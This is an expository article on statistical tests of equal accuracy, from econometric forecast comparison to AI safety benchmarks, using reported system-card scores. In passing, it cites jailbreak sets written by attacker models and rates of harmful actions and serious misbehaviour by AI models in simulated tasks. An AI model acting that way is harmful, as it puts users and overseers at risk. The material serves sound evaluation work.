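# Paired tests of equal accuracy between successive AI model versions on safety benchmarks: do they hold their nominal size?

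## What does a paired test claim when two model versions are compared?

A paired test of equal accuracy is a statistical check of whether two systems tested on the same cases differ in average error by more than chance would produce. Economists devised such tests to compare forecasts, such as two models' monthly predictions of inflation. Companies that build AI models now use similar tests when they replace one version of a model (the predecessor) with a new one (the successor), to check whether safety has declined. Any such test will sometimes raise a false alarm, meaning that it finds a difference when nothing has changed. The user sets the intended rate of false alarms in advance, usually at 5% of the cases in which nothing has changed. The actual rate can be quite different, and then the test's result can be misleading whether or not it finds a difference.

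### From a prompt to a score

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts designed to elicit output that a model's developer forbids. The developer sends each prompt to the model, and a grader, often a second AI model, applies a written policy to decide whether the response breaks the rules. One such collection, which OpenAI calls its Production Benchmarks, appears in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. It consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, in categories such as hate and self-harm, and OpenAI tests the model without the outer filters that protect ordinary users. The score is the share of responses that pass, so 0.925 means that 92.5% passed. Graders also make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals,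 OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

Some benchmarks produce a graded score. HealthBench scores medical answers by rubric points, with a correction for length. In OpenAI's simulated mental-health conversations, the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. For any benchmark, "loss" means the amount that counts against a model on one item. With pass/fail grading, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

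Both versions answer the same prompts because prompts differ enormously in difficulty. Otherwise, one version might look worse only because it got harder ones. The grader and the policy also have to stay the same, and scores from different reports do not meet that condition. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hate in the May 2026 card but 1.000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI warns there that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that scores from older cards are generally not comparable. A developer who wants a paired comparison therefore has to run the predecessor again.

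### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts with pass/fail grading. The predecessor fails 30 of them and the successor fails 42, including 20 that both fail.

| | Successor fails | Successor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor fails | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Predecessor passes | 22 | 948 | 970 |
| Total | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

The loss differential of a prompt is the successor's loss minus the predecessor's. It equals +1 on the 22 prompts that only the successor fails, −1 on the 10 that only the predecessor fails, and 0 on the other 968, where both versions got the same verdict. Its average is 12/1,000, or 0.012, which is the rise in the failure rate from 3.0% to 4.2%. All the evidence about a change therefore comes from the 32 discordant items, on which the verdicts differ.

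What pairing gains is easy to see in the variance. Write L_S and L_P for the losses of successor and predecessor and d for their difference:

Var(d) = Var(L_S) + Var(L_P) − 2 Cov(L_S, L_P)

The covariance is positive when the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example, it reduces the variance by more than half. With a separate set of prompts for each version, the developer would need nearly 2,200 prompts per set to measure the change with the same precision.

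### What the test can reject

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the two versions have the same expected loss, so that the loss differential averages zero over all the prompts the benchmark represents. With pass/fail grading, this means the chance that only the successor fails a prompt equals the chance that only the predecessor does. The hypothesis concerns only average loss, so two very poor models satisfy it if they are equally poor, and so does a successor that fixes ten old failures but introduces ten new ones of a different kind.

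OpenAI uses the exact McNemar test, which ignores the prompts on which the versions agree and treats each discordant item as a coin toss. If the null hypothesis is true, the coin is fair, and 32 tosses should split near 16 to 16. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. The test is called "exact" because it calculates this probability directly from the binomial distribution of coin tosses, without a bell-curve approximation. If the p-value is 5% or less, the developer rejects the null hypothesis and calls the change statistically significant.

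A two-sided test counts lopsided splits in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those that go against the successor. The choice can change the result at the 5% level. In the example, the two-sided p-value is 0.0501 and the one-sided p-value is 0.025. The one-sided test is appealing for a safety check because the developer fears a deterioration. But the developer has to choose the direction before seeing the scores, because testing in whichever direction the scores moved rejects a true null hypothesis about twice as often as the stated level.

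The nominal size of a test is the false rejection rate its user has chosen, and the actual size is the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis. If 100 pairs of versions are each equal in safety, a test with a nominal size of 5% should flag about five pairs. If it flags fifteen on average, its actual size is 15%, and a developer who trusts the nominal figure will spend a lot of time looking for regressions (drops in safety) that do not exist. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis, so a test that almost never rejects raises few false alarms but has very little power.

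Econometricians have studied the size of such tests for thirty years. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published their test of equal forecast accuracy in 1995. Like McNemar's test, it uses a list of loss differentials, and on pass/fail data from unrelated prompts both tests use the same two counts, 22 and 10 in the example. Later econometric work found conditions under which the Diebold-Mariano test rejects far too often. Some involve errors that persist over time, and others arise because the forecasting models first have to be estimated. In 2006 Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White responded to the estimation problem by changing the null hypothesis. AI developers can use these results if they know which of the conditions have a counterpart in their own comparisons.

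The choice of prompts also limits the claim. A rejection supports a statement about the kind of prompt in the benchmark, and benchmark prompts are seldom a fair sample of ordinary use. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The selection is stronger in the fixed jailbreak set of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, refused between 5.8% and 59.0% of these attacks, depending on the category, and Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low rates are expected, given where the prompts came from. The two models clearly differ on this set, but a successor that was different and no safer overall would also tend to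 look better on prompts chosen to defeat its predecessor. The same selection can hide a deterioration, because nobody has yet collected prompts that target the successor's new weaknesses.

### How OpenAI tests and reports

In its May 2026 card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model, in eight categories and put an asterisk next to each change that was significant under an exact paired McNemar test.

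| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.009 | no |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.927 | 0.957 | +0.030 | no |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −0.057 | no |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −0.077 | no |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.006 | no |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −0.164 | yes |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.806 | −0.051 | yes |
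| Sexual/minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 | no |

OpenAI describes the six categories without an asterisk as "comparable", which it defines as not significantly different. This is a weaker claim than "no worse". The 5.1-point fall in sexual content was significant, but the larger falls in hate (7.7 points) and extremism (5.7 points) were not.

The likely explanation is the number of prompts. OpenAI's table doesn't give prompt counts, but the extremism scores narrow the number down. Four successive Instant models scored 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943. If each prompt counts once, the smallest set that can produce these scores has 53 prompts, with 52 passes for 0.981 and 50 for 0.943. The next possible size is 105, but then GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed six prompts and its predecessor none. That split has a two-sided p-value of 0.03, so the category would carry an asterisk. It doesn't, so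 the set very probably has 53 prompts, and the test compared three failures with none, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. With its predecessor at 1.000, GPT-5.5 Instant would have had to score 0.887 or lower for the difference to get an asterisk.

Three months later, OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. It again used "comparably" to mean no significant difference, but this time did not name the test beside the scores. The exceptions were gore, where the score fell from 0.827 to 0.765, and sexual content, where it fell from 0.970 to 0.914. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model in the same release, the only exception was gore, where the score rose from 0.827 to 0.865. "Comparable" therefore excludes significant gains as well as significant losses, which fits a two-sided test.

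In the new evaluations for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences on these evaluations. With a pass/fail test at the 5% level, a gain of 17 points can be statistically insignificant only if the set has fewer than about a hundred prompts.

OpenAI does not always test in this way. On the May card's measure of gender stereotyping, where lower is better, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and its predecessor 0.0072. OpenAI concluded that there was no meaningful difference because the models' confidence intervals overlap. A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. Checking for overlap is a common shortcut but a poor test. If two scores are independent and have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only when the scores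 differ by more than 3.92 times the standard error of one score, while a proper two-sided test at 5% needs a difference of only 2.77 times. The shortcut therefore has an actual size of about 0.6%. When both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail together, the size falls further, and so does the power to detect a real deterioration.

OpenAI's reporting of uncertainty varies across the GPT-6 generation. The September card gives a separate 95% interval for each model's fixed jailbreak scores, which doesn't use the pairing. In the appendix on the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI dismisses two regressions on the Production Benchmarks, one on extremism and one on sexual content involving minors, as not statistically significant, but names no test next to the scores. The rates of harmful actions in simulated workplaces are given only as percentages, 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol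 and 3.4% for Astra, before any special instructions about asking the user for confirmation.

The largest paired comparison in that appendix has no test either, though one is easy to add. OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff's use and counted serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at the two highest severity levels, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 on the same tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were flagged for both models, which McNemar's test requires. If there were none, and each flag belongs to a separate task, the discordant items split 66 to 42 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. Each shared task would remove one item from both sides, keeping the gap at 24 but reducing the number of discordant items, which makes the p-value smaller. The improvement is therefore significant at the 5% level whatever the overlap, at least with respect to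 chance variation among tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on November 17, reports that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model stays within what its users and developers want. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this less reassuring. He expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so equal scores would mean that alignment is falling behind. A significance test cannot settle this dispute, because its null hypothesis is equal loss on a given set of prompts, and Mowshowitz questions what those prompts still measure.

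## How does the Diebold-Mariano test work, and when does it reject too often?

The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average loss differential by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. Most of the test's false rejections occur because the standard error is hard to estimate when the differentials depend on one another.

### The calculation

Suppose two forecasters predict inflation in each of T quarters, and write e_1t and e_2t for their errors in quarter t. The user first chooses a loss function L. A common choice is squared error, under which an error of two percentage points costs four times as much as an error of one point. The loss differential in quarter t is

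d_t = L(e_1t) − L(e_2t)

and the null hypothesis is E(d_t) = 0. Under squared error, this means that the two forecasters have the same mean squared error.

The next step is to average the T differentials, which gives d̄, and to ask how far d̄ could stray from zero by chance. If the differentials were independent, the variance of d̄ would be γ_0/T, where γ_0 is the variance of a single differential. But in data that arrive over time, a forecaster who does badly in one quarter often does badly in the next, so the covariances between quarters count as well. Write γ_j for the autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between differentials j quarters apart. The long-run variance is

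ω² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …)

and the variance of d̄ is approximately ω²/T in a long series. The test statistic is

DM = √T · d̄ / ω̂

where ω̂² is an estimate of ω². If the null hypothesis is true and the series is long, DM has approximately a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at 5% rejects when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Diebold and Mariano assumed very little about the forecasts. The errors can be non-normal and correlated between forecasters, and the forecasts can even come from a survey whose participants never explain their methods. (Forecasts from estimated models raise further questions.) They did assume that the loss differentials are stationary and weakly dependent. This means that the mean and variance are constant, the autocovariances depend only on the lag, and the dependence fades fast enough for ω² to be finite and for d̄ to be approximately normal.

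Suppose the correlation between differentials one quarter apart is 0.5 and halves with each additional quarter. Then ω² is three times γ_0, and 40 quarters contain about as much information on the mean as 13 independent observations. Using γ_0 in place of ω² makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, so a test with a nominal size of 5% rejects a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time. More data does not fix this, because the formula still omits the autocovariances.

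### Why errors overlap when forecasts look several steps ahead

A forecast made in March for the following March can't account for anything that happens in those twelve months. A forecast made in June for the following June has nine of the same months ahead of it, so a surprise in the autumn that makes one forecast inaccurate probably makes the other inaccurate too.

Let h be the number of periods between a forecast and its target, so that h = 4 for a one-year forecast made every quarter. In the simplest case, each error is the sum of the four quarterly shocks that arrived after the forecast. Consecutive errors share three of the four shocks, so their correlation is 3/4. The correlation falls to 1/2 and 1/4 at the next two lags and then to zero. If both forecasters' errors follow this pattern with normal shocks, the squared-error differentials have correlations of 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The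 long-run variance is then 2.75 times γ_0, and without a correction for the overlap the test has an actual size of about 24%.

This reasoning also shows where the correlation should stop. The error of an optimal forecast contains only news that arrived after the forecast, so errors h or more periods apart have nothing in common. Diebold and Mariano therefore used the sample autocovariances, written γ̂_j, up to lag h − 1 and no further:

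ω̂² = γ̂_0 + 2(γ̂_1 + … + γ̂_{h−1})

For forecasts one step ahead, only the ordinary sample variance γ̂_0 remains.

Real forecasts are often not optimal, and then the correlation can continue past lag h − 1. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) acknowledge this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* but still consider the cut-off reasonable and useful in practice. However, it can give badly misleading results. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) compared professional forecasters' estimates of the current quarter's US unemployment rate with a naive forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. With the sample variance alone, the statistic was 2.83, which looks like strong evidence for the professionals. But the loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, mainly because the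 naive forecast kept making similar errors. When the variance estimate included further autocovariances, the statistic fell to 1.81.

### Small samples

Even with the right cut-off, ω̂² tends to be too low. Because the true mean is unknown, the sample autocovariances use deviations from d̄, which always sum to zero. Adding up the sample autocovariances at every possible lag would therefore give exactly zero, whatever the data. Stopping at lag h − 1 avoids this but keeps part of the bias. The estimate is also noisy, and dividing by a noisy number makes extreme values of DM more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

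Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction for both problems. Their modified statistic is

MDM = √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T] · DM

and they compare it with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The fraction under the root has a simple meaning. If the differentials are in fact independent, the expected value of ω̂² is exactly that fraction of ω², so the factor cancels the average shortfall. With 16 forecasts four steps ahead, the fraction is 0.61. The factor is then 0.78 and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.13, so the original DM statistic has to exceed 2.73 before the corrected test rejects. With 1,000 observations and h = 1, the correction is negligible.

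The estimate ω̂² can be negative, because a few large negative autocovariances can outweigh γ̂_0. No rescaling helps in that case. Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates to be rare and suggested treating them as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically rejects.

The variance estimate is often negative in small samples with long horizons. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts with 8, 16, 32 or 64 observations and horizons of up to six steps, running each combination 10,000 times. At six steps, the estimate was negative in 37% to 42% of the runs with 8 observations, depending on the serial correlation, and in 12% to 22% of the runs with 16. With 64 observations, the share was below 2%. Harvey and colleagues list four economics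 papers that applied the test to fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more steps. When they matched a simulation to a published application with 21 forecasts of euro-area inflation three years ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

The next table gives the actual size of four versions of the test for forecasts six steps ahead, with serial correlation similar to that of US inflation forecasts. The nominal size here is 10%, not 5%.

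| Version of the test | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected test, negative variance counts as a rejection | 45.2% | 27.7% | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| Corrected test, negative variance counts as no rejection | 8.5% | 15.6% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Bartlett weights | 47.4% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 18.8% |
| Periodogram with fixed-smoothing critical values | 9.8% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

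Bartlett weights shrink each autocovariance in proportion to its lag, so the estimate is never negative. But they also shrink positive autocovariances that should count in full, so the test still rejects far too often. For one-step-ahead forecasts, however, the corrected test had an actual size between 8.5% and 10.3% at all four sample sizes. The 1997 correction therefore works when there are no autocovariances to estimate.

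### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

The last row of the table instead raises the critical value, using fixed-smoothing theory. Standard theory treats the estimate ω̂² as equal to the true value, which is a poor approximation with 20 or 40 observations. The higher critical value accounts for the noise in the estimate.

With Bartlett weights, the amount of noise depends on the bandwidth M, the lag at which the weights reach zero. Standard theory lets M/T shrink towards zero as the sample grows. The fixed-smoothing version holds this ratio, b = M/T, constant, and the 5% critical value for a two-sided test then depends on b. Coroneo and Iacone give the formula, which they take from earlier work by Kiefer and Vogelsang:

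q(b) = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

With 128 observations and M = 5, the critical value is 2.08. For the 40 unemployment forecasts, where M was 6, it is 2.41, so the statistic of 1.81 is well short of significance. If M equals the sample size, the critical value is 4.81.

The periodogram version breaks the series of differentials into waves of different frequencies and averages the strength of the m slowest ones, because slow movements make d̄ unreliable. This estimate can't be negative. The critical value comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives 2.45 for m = 3.

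The critical values and the variance estimate both contribute to the improvement. When Harvey and colleagues kept the periodogram estimate but went back to critical values with T − 1 degrees of freedom, they removed only about half of the excess rejections that Bartlett weights had caused in the worst cases. Coroneo and Iacone also tested the remedy on one-step forecasts with autocorrelated errors. With 120 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the strongest they tried, the test based on the sample variance rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. The fixed-smoothing tests kept the correct size throughout.

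The periodogram version has less power than the corrected Diebold-Mariano test, especially in tiny samples. In the simulations with 8 one-step forecasts, the corrected test detected a large difference in accuracy in 71% of the runs, while the periodogram version detected it in 56% with m = 2 and 36% with m = 1. The periodogram version is therefore worth using only when serial correlation is a concern.

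### When the differentials barely forget

Fixed-smoothing critical values still assume that dependence fades quickly relative to the sample length. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, examined what happens when it fades more slowly.

In Coroneo and Iacone's simulation, the outcome is the sum of a constant, a slowly moving predictor and some noise. One forecaster uses only the predictor, and the other uses only the constant. The constant is set so that both have the same mean squared error. The forecaster who uses only the constant does badly for as long as the predictor stays far from its mean, so the loss differential is persistent too. φ is the correlation between one value of the predictor and the next. The table shows how often a two-sided test with a nominal size of 5% rejected the true null hypothesis in 10,000 runs, using Bartlett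 weights and fixed-smoothing critical values.

| Sample and bandwidth | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.75 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 50, M = 3 | 5.4% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 79.8% |
| T = 50, M = 50 | 5.1% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 17.8% | 28.4% | 54.5% |
| T = 100, M = 4 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 25.9% | 44.7% | 76.0% |
| T = 100, M = 100 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 21.4% | 44.1% |

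Moderate dependence distorts the test's size only slightly, but at φ = 0.9 the actual size is nearly three times the nominal size or more, even with the most cautious bandwidth. A series that changes slowly can stay on one side of zero for an entire short sample. Its average is then far from zero and its deviations from that average are small, as they would be if there were a real difference in accuracy.

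A rejection in such data is almost no evidence that one forecaster is more accurate. In Coroneo and Iacone's simulations with T = 50 and M = 3, the test detected a real difference in accuracy in 87% of the runs at φ = 0. At φ = 0.8, it rejected in 15.7% of the runs when one forecaster was more accurate and in 15.2% when the two were equally accurate. At φ = 0.85, these rates were 16.9% and 20.4%, so the test rejected less often when the null hypothesis was false. According to their theory, this happens because the distribution of the statistic becomes the same whether or not the null hypothesis is true as φ approaches 1.

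Strong dependence is most likely when a good forecast is compared with a crude benchmark, because crude benchmarks err in the same direction for years. This can make it harder to show that a forecast beats a crude benchmark than that it beats a good one. In an application to euro-area inflation with 44 quarterly observations, a simple statistical model was more accurate at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2%, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy.

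Violations of the assumptions can also make the test reject too rarely. Suppose a single quarter, such as the first of a pandemic, produces a loss differential D that is far larger in absolute value than all the others. The average is then about D/T and the standard deviation about D/√T, so the statistic is about 1 in absolute value however large D is, and the test never rejects. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this for shocks that are large enough relative to the sample. The result has no counterpart in pass/fail benchmarks, where no differential can exceed 1 in absolute value.

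### From quarters to prompts

A benchmark replaces the T quarters with T prompts. If the prompts are independent draws, every autocovariance is zero and the long-run variance is simply γ_0, as it is for a one-step forecast. Setting h = 1 in the 1997 correction gives

MDM = √(T − 1) · d̄ / √γ̂_0

Here γ̂_0 is the sum of squared deviations from d̄ divided by T. The sample variance s² divides the same sum by T − 1, so the expression equals √T · d̄ / s, the ordinary paired t-statistic. The degrees of freedom also match, so the corrected Diebold-Mariano test is identical to the paired t-test when prompts are independent.

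Pass/fail scores simplify it further. Let b be the number of prompts that only the successor fails and c the number that only the predecessor fails. The differentials add up to b − c. Their squares add up to b + c, because every discordant item contributes exactly 1. The original statistic, without the small-sample factor, is therefore

DM = (b − c) / √[b + c − (b − c)²/T]

The term (b − c)²/T appears because γ̂_0 measures the spread of the differentials around their own average. But the null hypothesis says that their mean is zero, so the user can just as well measure the spread around zero. The term then disappears, leaving the statistic of McNemar's test in its normal-approximation form:

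(b − c) / √(b + c)

In the 1,000-prompt example, with 22 and 10 discordant items, the test statistic is 12/√32 = 2.12 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.034. Measuring the variance around the average difference instead of around zero gives 2.13, so the choice hardly matters on a benchmark of this size. The normal approximation matters more, since the exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.0501 on the same counts.

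The distortion from serial correlation does not carry over to benchmarks, because the order of the prompts in a benchmark file is arbitrary. If the developer shuffles the 1,000 prompts, b, c, d̄, the t-statistic and McNemar's statistic all stay the same. The sample autocovariances change, so a developer who ran the file through forecasting software with h = 6 would get a different answer for every shuffle.

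Allowing for serial correlation that isn't there can make the test reject too often on a small benchmark. Harvey and colleagues simulated errors with no serial correlation and applied the corrected test to 64 observations at a nominal size of 10%. The actual size was 10.3% at h = 1. At h = 6, which adds five unnecessary autocovariances to the formula, it was 14.8%, even when negative variances counted as non-rejections.

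A static set of independent prompts therefore cannot produce the false alarms that serial correlation causes in forecasting. Serial correlation requires ordered observations that depend on one another. A developer would have such data if it ran two versions side by side in deployment and compared their daily failure rates, since a popular new jailbreak might circulate for weeks. Prompts that are variants of one another pose a different problem because they remain related in any order.

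## What changes when the forecasts come from estimated models?

Most of the forecasts that economists compare come from statistical models whose parameters are estimated from past data. Errors in those estimates can make the usual standard error wrong, and when one model is a special case of the other, the normal approximation fails. Estimation also gives "equally accurate" two possible meanings.

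### Ideal and estimated parameters

Suppose the monthly change in an exchange rate equals a constant mean μ plus unpredictable noise with variance σ². One forecaster always predicts zero, and another predicts μ̂, the average change over R past months. With unlimited data, μ̂ would approach its ideal value, μ.

If μ were known, the mean model would have an expected squared error of σ² and the zero forecast would have σ² + μ², so the mean model would never be less accurate. But a forecaster has to estimate μ, and the estimate's variance of σ²/R raises the mean model's expected squared error to σ² + σ²/R. The zero forecast is therefore more accurate whenever μ lies between −σ/√R and σ/√R. If σ is 1% and R is 100 months, this range includes every mean change smaller than 0.1% a month in either direction.

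The same thing happens with more realistic models. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock. They forecast each series with the correct type of model and with a simpler one that ignores the previous shock. With 50 or 100 observations, the simpler model was more accurate over a sizable part of the parameter range.

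Whether a predictor matters at all is a question about ideal parameters. Someone who needs a forecast for next month cares instead about the loss at the estimates actually in use. Giacomini and White (2006) proposed a null hypothesis about this loss in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*.

### When estimation error changes the variance

West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how to test a hypothesis about ideal parameters when the forecasts use estimated ones. Let R be the number of observations used for estimation and P the number of forecasts evaluated. Sampling error in both the estimation and evaluation samples affects the average loss, but the usual standard error accounts only for the evaluation sample.

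The effect is easiest to calculate for a single forecaster and a test of bias, which asks whether the average forecast error is zero. Suppose the forecaster estimates μ once from R months and uses that estimate for the next P months. The average error is then the average noise in the evaluation months minus the average noise in the estimation months, and its variance is

σ²/P + σ²/R = (σ²/P)(1 + P/R)

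If P equals R, the true variance is twice what the usual formula gives, and a nominal 5% test has an actual size of 16.6%. If P is a tenth of R, the actual size is only 6.2%.

West's general formula also covers forecasters who update their estimates. For one parameter, the version in Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, a survey of these tests, simplifies to

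Ω = S + 2λ₁C + λ₂V

Here Ω is P times the variance of the average loss, and S is the long-run variance of the loss at the ideal parameter value. V comes from the error in the estimate, and C is the covariance between that error and the loss. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on P/R and on how the forecaster updates. The next table applies the formula to the test of bias with P = R.

| Estimation window | True variance relative to the usual formula | Actual size at a nominal 5% |
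|---|---|---|
| Fixed: estimate once | 2 | 16.6% |
| Recursive: add each new observation | 1 | 5.0% |
| Rolling: always use the latest R observations | 2/3 | 1.6% |

Updating reduces the variance because errors partly offset each other. When a month is unusually high, its forecast is too low, but that month then enters the estimation window and raises later forecasts. With a recursive window, the two extra terms in West's formula cancel exactly in this example, though not for every loss function.

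The extra terms also become negligible when P/R is close to zero, because both weights are then close to zero. Estimation error therefore matters little when the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample.

C and V also vanish, for a different reason, when the forecaster fits the model with the same loss function that the test uses. Both contain a factor F, the slope of expected loss with respect to the parameter. Least squares estimates the parameter value that minimizes expected squared error, and the slope is zero at that minimum, so a small error in the estimate has almost no effect on expected loss. The most common comparison in economics, squared errors from two least-squares models that are not special cases of each other, therefore needs no correction in large samples. If the user instead evaluates the same forecasts with a loss function that penalizes forecasts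 that are too low more than those that are too high, F is generally not zero and the correction matters again.

"Almost no effect" is an approximation that applies to models with few parameters. In the exchange-rate example, estimating one mean raises expected loss by σ²/R, and a model with 30 estimated parameters has a similar increase for each one. The econometrician Anatolyev studied the case in which the number of predictors grows with the sample. Depending on the situation, estimation error then either adds variance, as in West's theory, or shifts the average loss, which has no counterpart when there are few predictors.

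### When one model is a special case of the other

Two models are nested if the larger one becomes the smaller one when some of its parameters equal zero. The zero forecast is the mean model with μ = 0, so these two models are nested. If μ is zero, their forecasts at the ideal parameters are identical, so the loss differential there is zero in every month and has no variance. West's theory requires a positive variance, so it doesn't apply. The forecasts in the data then differ only because of estimation error.

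The exchange-rate example shows what this does to the test. Let y_t be the change in month t, and suppose the second forecaster estimates the mean once. The loss differential, with positive values in favour of the mean model, is

d_t = y_t² − (y_t − μ̂)² = 2μ̂y_t − μ̂²

Given the estimate μ̂, and with a true mean of zero, this differential has a mean of −μ̂² and a standard deviation of 2σ|μ̂|. Both shrink towards zero as R grows. But the test statistic is a ratio, and with many forecasts it behaves like

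DM ≈ Z − ½√(P/R) · |W|

where Z and W are independent standard normal variables, Z from the evaluation months and W from the estimation months. The second term is never positive, so it shifts the statistic to the left, against the larger model. Collecting more data doesn't remove the shift if P and R grow in proportion.

Economists usually run this comparison as a one-sided test, because they want to know whether the extra predictor helps. At a nominal 5%, the actual size is 3.9% when P/R is 0.1, 2.5% when P equals R and 1.5% when P is four times R. A two-sided test rejects too often. Its actual size is 8.0% when P equals R and 16.6% when P is four times R, and most of the rejections favour the zero forecast. These rejections are false if the hypothesis concerns ideal parameters, but correct if it concerns the forecasts in use, because the estimated mean does forecast slightly worse than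 zero. Clark and West (2005) showed in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference* that any estimated linear model has the same disadvantage when compared with a forecast of no change.

In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (1999) measured the distortion for regression models. They simulated a series that depends only on its own past. The smaller model used that past, and the larger one added the past of a second, irrelevant variable. They re-estimated both models recursively, starting from R = 100 observations. The table shows how often, in 50,000 simulations, a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test with a nominal size of 10% rejected in favour of the larger model. The corrected critical values come from the statistic's actual distribution when models are nested.

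| Critical values | Lags in the true model | P = 10 | P = 20 | P = 40 | P = 100 | P = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 8.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Normal | 2 | 8.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrected | 1 | 15.4% | 13.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| Corrected | 2 | 13.9% | 12.6% | 11.8% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

With R = 50 and P = 250, the test with normal critical values rejected only 0.4% and 0.2% of the time. In their 2010 survey, Clark and McCracken repeated the exercise with rolling windows and data that resembled US inflation. At the same nominal size of 10%, the median actual size was 2%, and the test rejected too often only in a few cases with very few forecasts.

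The test can instead reject too often if the smaller model is wrong. In simulations where the true series had two lags, a standard selection criterion included only one of them 67% of the time with R = 100. The irrelevant variable was correlated with the missing lag and acted as a substitute for it. At P = 100, the test rejected in 14.7% of the simulations with normal critical values and 37.5% with the corrected ones. A researcher relying on those rejections would have credited the irrelevant variable with the influence of the omitted lag.

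Like nested regressions, two nearly identical AI versions produce loss differentials with little variation. Almost all of the differentials between the two versions are zero, which causes problems on small benchmarks.

### Two repairs

The handicap of the larger model has a simple form. Write ŷ_1 and ŷ_2 for the forecasts of the smaller and larger models, and e_1 and e_2 for their errors. Then

e_1² − e_2² = −2e_1(ŷ_1 − ŷ_2) − (ŷ_1 − ŷ_2)²

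If the extra predictors are useless, the first term on the right averages about zero. The last term is negative whenever the forecasts differ. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed adding it back. For each forecast, the user computes

f = e_1² − [e_2² − (ŷ_1 − ŷ_2)²]

and runs an ordinary one-sided t-test on the average of f, rejecting above 1.645 for a nominal size of 5%. In the exchange-rate example f equals 2μ̂y_t, the shift disappears and the statistic is approximately standard normal. For general regressions the distribution is only close to normal, and the actual size tends to be slightly below the nominal one. Across 48 sets of simulations at a nominal 5%, the median actual size was 4.1% with the adjustment and 0.3% without it. The adjustment also recovers some power. In a simulation of stock returns that really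 were slightly predictable, with R = 120 and P = 360, the adjusted test detected this 19.0% of the time at a nominal 10%, and the unadjusted test 3.1%.

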